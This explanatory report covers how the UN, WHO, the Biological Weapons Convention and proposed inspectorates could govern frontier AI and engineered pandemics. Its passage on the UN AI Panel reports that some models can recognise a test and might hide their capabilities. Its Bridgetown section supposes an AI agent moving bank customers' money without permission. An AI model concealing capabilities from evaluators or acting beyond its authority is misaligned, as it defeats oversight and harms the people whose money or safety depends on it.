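# The United Nations and other international bodies in governing AI and engineered pandemics

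## What international bodies can and cannot do

International bodies are organisations and treaty systems through which governments act together. The largest is the United Nations (UN), with 193 member states. Among the narrower bodies, the World Health Organization (WHO) coordinates states on health, and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), a 1972 treaty with 189 states parties, bans biological weapons. Governments, companies and researchers now disagree about what such bodies should do about the newer dangers of frontier AI and engineered pandemics. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which a few companies build. An engineered pandemic would begin with the intentional or accidental release of a pathogen that people had deliberately altered or built.

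Some people want the UN to take the lead, while others want an international inspectorate like the one that checks nuclear sites. Still others would leave control to national governments, or rely on small groups of willing states and industry standards. Each position depends on a view of what existing international bodies can do. These bodies can bring states together, write common rules, collect information and, if states agree, check whether they keep their commitments. They cannot force a powerful state to do anything, and they normally reach companies and laboratories only through governments.

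### Why people discuss the two dangers together

AI and biological research are both dual use, since the same knowledge and equipment can serve peaceful or harmful ends. Private companies and laboratories do much of the work, so a government may know little about it until something goes wrong. The harm would also cross borders, because an outbreak spreads with travellers and people worldwide can use a model trained in one country.

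Another, more direct link is that AI may help people do dangerous biology. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum* (Khotcholava, 2026), written for the UN's disarmament research institute, already counts AI-enabled risks among the threats that the convention has to cover. It is much less clear how much AI helps.

The best public test so far is a randomised trial by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The participants worked alone for eight weeks on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half had the internet with AI tools blocked. The other half had the internet and the mid-2025 frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers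 that normally screen for dangerous requests. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which is not a statistically significant difference.

The null result is weaker than it looks, though. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group did somewhat better on intermediate steps, with a larger share of its members getting through 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. A pooled analysis, added afterwards, estimated the gain on a typical task at about 1.4 times, with a plausible range from 0.74 (AI makes things worse) to 2.62. Hong and colleagues also caution against treating their result as a worst case. They left out obtaining materials and setting up a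 laboratory, which would make a real attempt harder, but they also tested beginners, and the models are now more than a year old.

The developers' own ratings for 2026 are more worrying. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the company treats all three models in that family as "High" capability for biological and chemical risk. A model counts as High if it could meaningfully help a novice to create severe biological harm. This is partly a precaution: when OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating in 2025, it acknowledged that it had no definitive evidence that the model met the threshold. (GPT-5 was also one of the models in the trial, from the day of its release.)

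Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with known chemical or biological weapons and CB-2 for help with novel ones. In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but judged that the model fell short of CB-2. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports the same conclusion on CB-2 for the model's successor. MCNAIR, a group that reviewed the public evidence for that conclusion, noted that it depends on labour-intensive evaluations and called for third-party assessment.

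I don't think these findings contradict the trial.

The trial measured what untrained people achieved in the lab with 2025 models. The ratings are the companies' judgments of what newer models could do, and CB-2 is about expert teams. The trial is the stronger evidence on beginners and points to a modest benefit at most. For skilled groups using current models, there is little public evidence beyond the developers' assessments.

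### The General Assembly, the Security Council and the Secretary-General

The General Assembly is the UN body in which every member state has one vote. Under Article 10 of the United Nations Charter, it may discuss almost anything and make non-binding recommendations. It has firmer powers over the UN itself, including approving the budget and setting up new bodies, according to the United Nations' *Functions and powers of the General Assembly*. It used this last power in August 2025 to create a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI governance, as reported in the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

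The Security Council has 15 members, and Article 25 of the United Nations Charter commits all UN member states to carry out its decisions. It can impose sanctions, such as asset freezes and arms embargoes, and authorise military force. But a decision of substance needs nine votes in favour, with none of the five permanent members voting against it: the United States, China, France, Russia and the United Kingdom. According to *What Does the UN Security Council Do?*, a guide from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, Russia (including its Soviet years) had vetoed 162 resolutions by August 2026 and the United States 95. Changing the voting rule would require an amendment to the Charter, which all five would have to ratify.

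The veto matters a great deal for AI because most of the leading developers are in the United States or China. The Security Council could in theory impose AI rules on every country, but either of those two could veto them.

The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, can call meetings and propose agreements but cannot make states accept them. The office has one investigative power relevant to engineered pandemics. If any member state reports a possible use of chemical or biological weapons, the Secretary-General can send a fact-finding team and report the results to all members. The UN has no standing team for this, so the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) keeps a list of experts and laboratories, according to its *Secretary-General's Mechanism for Investigation of Alleged Use of Chemical and Biological Weapons*. UNODA's *Past UNSGM Investigations* lists investigations in Mozambique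 and Azerbaijan in 1992 and in Syria in 2013, all of which concerned chemical weapons. The mandate covers only alleged weapons use, so it would not apply to an accidental laboratory leak.

### The consensus rule

UN bodies prefer to adopt texts by consensus, meaning that no state formally objects, though states may still disagree with parts of the text. *Revisiting consensus in multilateral disarmament negotiations* (Ebo and Prizeman, 2026) describes a growing practice of joining consensus while "dissociating" from particular passages. The United States did this with four paragraphs of a UN report on cybersecurity in July 2025.

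About 80% of General Assembly resolutions pass by consensus, according to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*. States seek consensus because they are more likely to act on a non-binding resolution if they have all agreed to the wording. But this also lets one state hold up all the others, and Ebo and Prizeman report complaints, especially from Mexico, that consensus has turned into a veto.

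In the Assembly, states can get around an objection by calling a vote, but at some conferences they cannot. The rules of the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons let any single country block an agreement, according to the Associated Press story *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, published by WFTV. Most countries supported work toward a new treaty, but the talks in November 2026 ended with an agreement to keep working on a possible accord until 2028.

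When a few states block a treaty at a conference that requires consensus, its supporters can sometimes take it to a body that decides by vote. In 2013 Syria, Iran and North Korea blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at such a conference. Days later the General Assembly adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions, according to *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?*. A vote like this settles a treaty's text but cannot make the states that objected join.

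### How a treaty becomes law

A treaty creates legal duties for the states that accept it. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* defines each stage of making one. States negotiate a text and then adopt it, which fixes the wording. They adopt it by a two-thirds vote at a conference, unless they choose another rule, or by a resolution of an international organisation. A state that then signs the treaty shows that it intends to continue the process, and must not undermine the treaty's purpose in the meantime. For most large treaties, a state takes on the duties only when it ratifies. The gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any laws it needs. The treaty enters into force once enough states have ratified it, and it binds only states that have ratified it.

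A treaty can stall between any two of these stages. WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025, but it cannot open for signature until they finish an annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS). Under this planned system, states would share pathogens and receive a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and drugs. The target for finishing the annex is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026). Signature and ratification come after that, so the agreement will bind no state for at least two years after its adoption.

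### How a treaty reaches a company

Treaties are agreements between states, so an AI company or a private laboratory cannot normally be a party to one. Suppose a treaty required every AI developer to report dangerous test results. A company would have to comply once its government had ratified the treaty and passed a law with penalties. If the government never ratified the treaty, the company would have no duty to report under it. If the government ratified it but passed no law, the government would be breaking its promise to other states, but the company might not be breaking any law. In some countries a ratified treaty takes effect in the courts directly, but a reporting duty would still need a regulator to receive the reports. Many governments struggle to pass the laws that treaties require. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* (2012) quotes a Secretary-General's report on countries that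 lack the expertise and resources to take part fully in treaties, especially where they need new national laws.

The Security Council can impose obligations on states without waiting for them to join a treaty. In 2004, its Resolution 1540 required all states to adopt laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from non-state groups. Each government still had to write and apply its own laws. The Council can also sanction particular people, but it relies on governments to freeze their accounts.

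Many safety decisions therefore rest with companies and their home governments. No treaty sets a minimum rate at which AI models must refuse high-risk biological prompts, for example. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, found in its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* that OpenAI's model refused 66% of such prompts, while the best performers on the same test refuse more than 90%.

### Five functions

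International bodies do five kinds of work, and a body that does one well may not do another at all. Convening means bringing states together to talk. Setting norms means agreeing on what states should or must do, in binding or non-binding form. Sharing information means collecting facts and passing them on. Verification means checking whether a party keeps its commitments, through declarations, inspections or technical means. Enforcement means penalizing a party that has broken a commitment.

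The table also includes the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the treaty banning chemical weapons.

| Body | Convening | Setting norms | Sharing information | Verification | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Recommendations | Commissions studies | None of its own | None |
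| Security Council | 15 members | Can bind all UN members | Receives reports | Can order investigations | Sanctions or force, subject to veto |
| WHO | Its member states | Binding health regulations, treaties, advice | Collects outbreak reports | No inspectorate | None |
| BWC | Meetings of its parties | Binding ban | Declarations by states | No inspectorate | None of its own |
| IAEA | Its member states | Nuclear safety standards | Nuclear data and reports | Inspects nuclear sites | Can report breaches to the Security Council |
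| OPCW | Its member states | Carries out a binding ban | Declarations by states | Inspects and investigates | Can restrict a member's rights or refer a case to the UN |
| UN AI Panel | No | No | Scientific assessments | No | No |
| Global Dialogue | All UN members, yearly | Discussion only | Exchange of views | No | No |

The IAEA and the OPCW have inspectors because states agreed by treaty to let them in. When inspectors find a serious breach, the Security Council decides on the strongest penalties, and any permanent member can veto them. The Secretary-General's mechanism is the only international means of investigating alleged use of biological weapons, and no international body has the power to inspect an AI developer.

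## The case for starting at the United Nations

António Guterres, whose term as UN Secretary-General ends in December 2026, concedes that the institutions founded after the Second World War, including the UN, are poorly equipped for AI. He argues that power, which used to shift between countries, is now moving from governments to a few companies and individuals. He still wants the UN to lead because it is the only body that represents the whole world and so has the legitimacy, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). His technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, agrees, as does the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries that often negotiate together at the UN.

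Supporters of starting at the United Nations argue that countries that do not build AI need a say in how the world governs it, and that governments need a shared body of evidence before they can agree on rules.

### Countries that do not build AI

The UN's trade and development agency counted 118 countries, most of them developing ones, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), the 40-expert body usually called the UN AI Panel, cites that figure in its Preliminary Report. People in those countries still use AI models. *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion article in South Africa's *Mail & Guardian*, argues that they may bear a disproportionate share of the resulting fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks and job disruption.

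Besides fairness, there is a practical argument about safety. The Panel found that current models produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Safeguards may also miss local kinds of misuse, such as a scam in East Africa that runs through mobile money in a local language. A developer that tests mainly in English could miss both problems. Gill told the journalist Mark Leon Goldberg, in *A Summit in Barbados Offers an Opportunity for Global Cooperation*, that risks arise wherever people deploy AI without adequate safeguards or knowledge of local conditions, not only in the few frontier laboratories. Poorer countries are also less able to respond when something goes wrong. High-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to World Bank figures that Gill cites in Global Issues' *Bridgetown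 AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

This is a good reason to involve every country in testing models and reporting incidents, but a weaker reason to expect results on the most extreme dangers, because rules that other countries agree on would not bind the leading American and Chinese developers at home.

Buyers do have some leverage, though. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wants governments to make it a condition of sale that they can cut off a model in an emergency. She also thinks a company should pay if its AI agent hacks a Barbadian bank. A developer could afford to lose a customer as small as Barbados, but a hundred countries with the same condition would be harder to ignore, which is a practical reason for them to coordinate.

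For engineered pandemics, nearly every country already belongs to the WHO and the BWC, and the main disagreement is over what those bodies should be able to do. For AI, supporters of the UN first had to create a place for all countries to meet.

### Creating the Panel and the Dialogue

Guterres appointed an advisory body on AI in 2023. Its 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, presented the UN as the leading forum for cross-border risks of this size. In September 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology annexed to a General Assembly resolution. The Compact is non-binding, but Guterres, in UNDG's *Great Power, Greater Responsibility*, called it the first universal agreement on governing AI. In the Compact, governments agreed to create a scientific panel and begin a global dialogue.

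The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), adopted in August 2025 as resolution 79/325, settled the details. The Panel's members serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The Panel reviews existing research and publishes one summary report a year, with shorter briefs as needed. The report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it. The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year, alongside other UN conferences.

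The resolution also keeps both bodies small. They may deal only with non-military AI, and the UN staff who support them must rely on existing budgets and voluntary donations. The Assembly can decide whether to continue them when it reviews the Compact in the session that opens in September 2027. These limits probably helped the resolution pass without a vote.

That consensus lasted less than six months. In February 2026 Guterres nominated 40 people to the Panel, and the United States, which now described the Panel as overreach by the UN, asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The United States and Paraguay voted no, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine's delegate said his country supported the Panel but objected to the Russian nominee, whom he linked to a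 state-owned bank. The other 72 member states did not record a vote. The Panel therefore has broad support, but the country with the most advanced AI industry opposes it.

### The Panel's first report

The Panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members took office. The Panel's Co-Chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The first full report will follow in 2027.

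Much of the evidence concerns how few countries and companies control AI. In 2025, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, which are large groups of linked chips. China had 15% and everyone else had 10%. These figures exclude clusters that their owners keep secret. American institutions produced 59 notable models that year, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Private companies built 91% of them. At several steps in the supply chain, a single firm has at least 80% of the world market. One such firm is the Dutch company ASML, whose machines print the most advanced chips.

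Guterres uses this concentration to argue that most countries have had no say in decisions that will affect them. His critics can cite the same figures, because if two countries hold 90% of the leading computing power, an agreement that both ignore would leave most frontier development untouched.

The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma". Policymakers need evidence to make good decisions about AI, but AI develops so quickly that by the time the evidence exists, it may be too late to act on it.

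Several problems cause the delay. Developers know far more about their models than anyone else and design most of the safety tests. Government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. The tests also become less useful as models improve. On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the best models now answer about 95% correctly, up from 36% in 2023, so the test can no longer distinguish between the most capable models. Some models may have memorised the answers during training. Others can recognise a test and might then hide what they can do.

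This is awkward for anyone who wants shared evidence to come before shared rules, since the rules will be late if the evidence always is. The Panel can do little to speed things up, because it reviews existing research and has no right to see a company's data.

Bengio answers that governments can treat scientific uncertainty as a reason to act. In the United Nations (2026) announcement of the report, he stated that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase. Medicine regulators already work this way, since they require a company to show that a drug is safe before selling it. Guterres made the same comparison in July when he proposed a pledge on AI that children can use. Under the pledge, companies would have to test such systems for child safety, with independent oversight, before deploying them.

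Guterres has not waited for the full report either. He asked for a framework on AI risk less than five months after the preliminary report. So in practice, "evidence first" seems to mean that governments should have a common reference document when they negotiate, which is a much weaker requirement than proof of harm.

Another objection is that the Panel repeats existing work, since Bengio also chairs the International AI Safety Report, which the British government commissioned. The Panel replies that other assessments are limited by geography or sector, or lack continuity, while it is a standing UN body with members from every region. Two reviews of the same published research are bound to overlap, but a government that distrusts a British-commissioned report may be more willing to accept the findings of a panel the General Assembly appointed.

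A more international panel might also notice different things, because most research on the effects of AI comes from rich, English-speaking countries and its results do not always hold elsewhere. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, employment has fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages.

It is too early to tell whether the Panel will help governments see if their policies work. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) recommended a way of rating risks that the experts could repeat every year, so that governments could compare the results. Governments could make the first comparison in 2027 at the earliest.

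### The Geneva Dialogue

Governments discussed the Preliminary Report at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Delegations from 163 countries attended, along with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, which is the best evidence so far for his claim about universality.

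The Dialogue's two Co-Chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, then wrote a summary. It lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out:

- AI could do a great deal for development but also carries wide-ranging risks, and countries need the capacity to use and govern it as well as access to it.
- Large gaps remain in computing power, data, skills and institutions, and closing them will take sustained investment and cooperation.
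- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

None of this commits a state to anything. The Co-Chairs wrote the summary themselves, and the countries in the room did not negotiate or adopt it. Even if they had, it would be hard to tell whether a state had broken it. The second point calls for investment without saying who should pay, how much or by when. The third comes closest to a duty, but a government could meet it by saying it had considered human rights and changing nothing. None of the four points mentions tests for frontier models or reports of serious incidents.

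Rebecca Finlay and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's technology minister, led the Dialogue's safety discussions and wanted a lot more than that. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026), they argued that developers should publish their safety protocols and release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They complained that the scientists who study AI's risks and the diplomats who negotiate about them work on separate tracks, with no structured way to talk. They want a formal channel between the Panel and the negotiators before the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

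That meeting could produce something firmer. Resolution 79/325 instructs the Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The result would still be non-binding, but governments would find it harder to disown wording they had negotiated.

### The framework that Guterres proposed in Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026 Guterres and Mottley hosted a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados. Gill counted 135 leaders who mentioned AI in their General Assembly speeches that September, up from about 50 in 2025 and three in 2017. At the summit, Guterres asked states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, backed by "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*.

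According to allAfrica, the framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, clear standards and basic transparency requirements. It would also include independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that could not otherwise implement it. Gill would add common terminology and a way for countries to learn from each other's serious incidents and near misses.

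Before the summit, Gill described the framework as something countries could use to build their own national AI safety systems, saying, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation." Each government would still make its own choices about AI law, but the aim is for their terms, tests and reports to be compatible.

Suppose a bank in one country used an AI agent that began to move customers' money without permission, and the bank's regulator traced the fault to the underlying model. With a common system for classifying and reporting incidents, the regulator could send a warning that regulators elsewhere would understand, and they could check banks that used the same model. The countries would not need to have the same AI law or ratify anything. Governments have good reason to take part, since each gains from the others' warnings. A government that disliked the arrangement could stay out without blocking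 the rest.

Independent evaluation is much harder to arrange without a treaty, because evaluators need access to the model and a voluntary framework cannot provide it. So independent evaluation, the part of the proposal that matters most for frontier AI, depends on companies or on the governments of the United States and China.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), an assessment of the Geneva meeting, comes to a similar conclusion. It argues that the UN's approach cannot bind the two leading powers but can help other countries align their rules. It favours a proposal from Costa Rica for a basic level of compatibility by 2027, which could include comparable risk categories and tests in many languages. Governments can do this technical work even while the big powers disagree.

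The summit produced little that anyone could enforce, and the organisers had planned no negotiated outcome. The summit closed with the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which urges governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in developing countries, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The organisers expected a senior American diplomat and some Chinese experts to attend, but Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no sign that either government had committed to the framework.

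Gill defends Bridgetown as a starting point and says a meeting of this kind was never meant to negotiate rules. He pointed to three more chances to act in 2027: the New York Dialogue in May, an AI summit in Switzerland in June and the G20 summit of large economies in December, which falls after Guterres's deadline. Guterres will have left office before these meetings. His successor cannot abolish the Dialogue, because the General Assembly created it, but Chatham House warns that it could become a lower priority.

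The summit also left out military uses of AI, in keeping with the limits in resolution 79/325. In July, Guterres told the Geneva meeting that the same models and chips had already moved onto the battlefield (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety*). The omission probably makes it easier for military powers to attend, but the framework would not cover an army's own AI systems, including any used in biological research. Talks on autonomous weapons continue in a separate, slower process.

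### Who would pay

A country without trained staff or computing power cannot run the common tests, however well other governments design them. The UN's plans therefore put great weight on capacity-building, meaning help with skills, equipment and institutions. They include a network of national centres that share expertise. More than 20 countries had nominated centres by July, and the network had 27 by November, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). Participants in Bridgetown also proposed that neighbouring countries share pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI.

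The most ambitious part is a Global Fund to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power. Its target is about $3 billion in initial pledges, but the summit's declaration named no funders. The full amount would be less than 1% of private investment in AI infrastructure in 2025, which Guterres put at nearly half a trillion dollars. The fund so far has neither financing nor measurable progress, and the South Centre, a research organisation run by developing countries, told the Geneva meeting in *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that international commitments need both.

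It is also unclear whether this money would make AI safer, since a fund for chips and skills might mostly help countries use more AI. Gill sees no conflict, because he thinks people will adopt AI more widely once they trust it. Many governments come to the UN mainly for development. China's delegate urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue", and two of the four points of convergence from Geneva are largely about capacity-building. Development aid gives over a hundred countries a reason to take part, but it also takes up time and money that could go to preventing the worst accidents.

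### The comparison with climate science

Critics doubt that any of this will lead to rules. The Indian Express opinion article *AI global governance needs China to sign on* calls the UN's panel, along with various international principles and summit declarations, "vocabulary without obligation".

Defenders of the UN can reply that international cooperation on climate change started the same way. Governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988, and it has never had the power to make rules. But its first report, in 1990, informed the negotiations on the 1992 UN climate convention, which nearly every country has joined.

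The comparison shows that a panel without powers can help to prepare a treaty within a few years. The later record is less reassuring. The first binding emissions cuts, under the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, did not take effect until 2005. The United States never ratified the protocol, and global emissions continued to rise.

AI is also harder to study from the outside. Climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without oil companies' permission, whereas much of the evidence on frontier AI belongs to its developers. The two panels also work differently. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, which is slow but makes the findings hard for them to reject later. The AI Panel's members had full discretion over their report and finished it quickly, so a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to the report.

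The UN's work could matter more after a disaster than it does now. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis. If so, having common terms, tests and reporting channels ready beforehand would help, because governments in a hurry tend to adopt what already exists. Governments would still have to persuade the countries that host AI developers to let anyone check those developers.

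## The case for an international inspectorate

At the Security Council's first meeting on AI, in July 2023, Guterres called for a new UN body to help govern the technology. CNN's *UN Secretary General embraces calls for a new UN agency on AI* (2023) reports that he compared it with the agencies for nuclear energy and aviation safety. The UN has since created the Panel and the Dialogue, but neither can inspect anything. Supporters of an international inspectorate want a body whose staff can enter a data centre or a laboratory, check what is happening and report violations.

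The argument for an inspectorate starts from governments' mistrust of one another. If the United States and China both promised not to train models beyond a certain level of danger, either could cheat in secret, and a government that suspects its rival of cheating has a strong reason to cheat too. Common terms and tests, like those Guterres proposed in Bridgetown, would not remove the suspicion. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expect that some states would stay out of a high-stakes agreement for fear that others would secretly break it.

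The same reasoning applies to biological weapons, but in 2001 negotiators failed to agree on a protocol that would have provided inspectors for the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC). The most detailed recent designs for an inspectorate are for AI.

### From self-reporting to inspections

Ho and colleagues list eight things an international body could do about advanced AI. It could support safety research, build expert agreement on risks, develop frontier models and help more countries use them. It could also set standards, help governments apply them, monitor compliance and control inputs such as chips.

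They then group these functions into four possible institutions. The first is an expert commission, a role the UN AI Panel now partly fills. The second would spread access to AI, and the third would pool researchers for joint safety work. The fourth, an Advanced AI Governance Organization, comes closest to an inspectorate. It would set standards, help governments meet them and perhaps monitor compliance.

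Monitoring can take very different forms. Governments can report on themselves, as they do under the Paris climate agreement. An agency can audit a government's regulations and enforcement, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does for air safety. Or inspectors can look for large data centres and go inside, roughly as the IAEA does with nuclear sites. Ho and colleagues warn that states will find it harder to agree on more intrusive checks.

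They leave open which countries would join. A small group of countries with frontier developers could decide faster, but might struggle to recruit others later. To attract members, the organisation could offer access to AI models or computing power, and members could restrict AI imports from countries that stayed out.

### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes a version of the aviation model. Any state could join an International AI Organization, which would set minimum safety standards and certify countries rather than companies. Each country's regulator would license and inspect its developers, and the organisation would check the regulator's work. The organisation could also do the monitoring for countries that lacked the staff.

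The penalty for failing certification would be lost trade. Certified countries would ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified ones and could refuse to sell them specialised chips. A country might have to impose these bans to keep its own certificate, which would address a common weakness of sanctions, that each government wants the others to bear the cost.

Aviation already works much like this. ICAO audits how well countries oversee their airlines but cannot punish countries that fail. The American regulator can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country does not meet ICAO standards.

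An advantage of the design is that no foreign inspector would need to enter a frontier lab. Trager and colleagues note that states are believed to have used the IAEA to learn technological secrets, and American and Chinese developers would worry about the same thing.

The trade penalty, however, is weakest against the countries where it matters most. A large market can do without one small country's airlines. But if the American regulator went easy on American developers, other countries could penalize it only by giving up American AI products and anything made with them, and few could do that. The design also covers only civilian AI, so a government could exempt a dangerous project by handing it to the army.

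### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, wants a much stricter regime. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full treaty for it. The treaty would halt progress towards artificial superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) until researchers can make it safe, which could take decades. They think that building it with anything like current methods could cause human extinction.

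The United States and China would lead and would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. A technical body under the Council would run the inspections. The drafters expect that the two countries together could persuade or pressure nearly every other country into joining.

The limits use the number of calculations, or floating-point operations (FLOP), that go into training a model:

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, governments would ban training. This is below the level of many existing models. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴.
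- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code and data in advance. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone could train a model without permission.

Governments would also have 120 days to move every large group of AI chips into declared facilities. A group counts as large if it has more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. This limit is low enough that someone hiding chips just under it could not realistically train a banned model. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP but about two years to reach 10²⁴.

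Counting operations is not enough, because developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. Scher and colleagues estimate that the computing needed has historically fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years and escape monitoring entirely. The treaty would therefore ban research that makes training more efficient. The drafters admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", and the ban is probably the hardest part of the treaty to police, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of this research.

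If one country suspected another of a violation, it could ask for a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. A violator could face extra monitoring, sanctions and the loss of its chips. As a last resort, any member could sabotage or bomb the facilities, including those of a country that never joined. A country could leave with 12 months' notice, but only after giving up its large chip clusters.

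Challenge inspections under the draft need the consensus of the Executive Council, which is a serious gap because the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. In practice, each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to monitor the other, which the draft encourages. That makes the treaty more like a Cold War arms control agreement between two rivals than an IAEA for AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for the treaty does not exist and suggest starting with transparency measures.

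### Proposals from 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the most prominent plan of 2026 in July. He wants a standards body backed by Washington and funded by the leading AI companies, with a majority of independent experts on its board. At first, companies would voluntarily submit their models before release for up to 30 days of testing for cyber, biological and deception risks. If the tests proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States, according to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*. The Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Hassabis also suggested the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger warranted it.

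The heads of OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI welcomed the plan. The proposed body would be less intrusive than an inspectorate, since it would test finished models that companies hand over and would not search for hidden ones. Its authority would come from American law, and Hassabis does not explain how it would get Chinese developers to take part.

A 2025 plan by Robinson would create a body closer to the IAEA. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), the UN would convene an International Artificial Intelligence Agency, and the United States and China would start negotiating immediately so that an initial version could exist by 2028.

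### The IAEA's record

The nuclear inspectorate that these designs borrow from is large. In 2025 its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days at over 1,400 facilities, and it drew conclusions about 179 states, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. Much of the work is accounting. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors check that none is missing.

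This system failed badly in Iraq. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. Inspectors visited the facilities Iraq declared, while it ran a secret weapons programme at others. The inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, and *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) notes that they relied partly on intelligence agencies and whistleblowers to do so.

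Governments responded by giving the agency more power. In 1997 they approved the Additional Protocol, a model agreement that requires a state to declare far more of its nuclear activity. It also lets inspectors visit undeclared places at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of uranium or plutonium.

Other nuclear agreements have improved in a similar way. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), a study done mostly under contract to OpenAI, looked at three types of agreement. Early checks had significant failures, but the strongest widely used system for each type had no known major failures.

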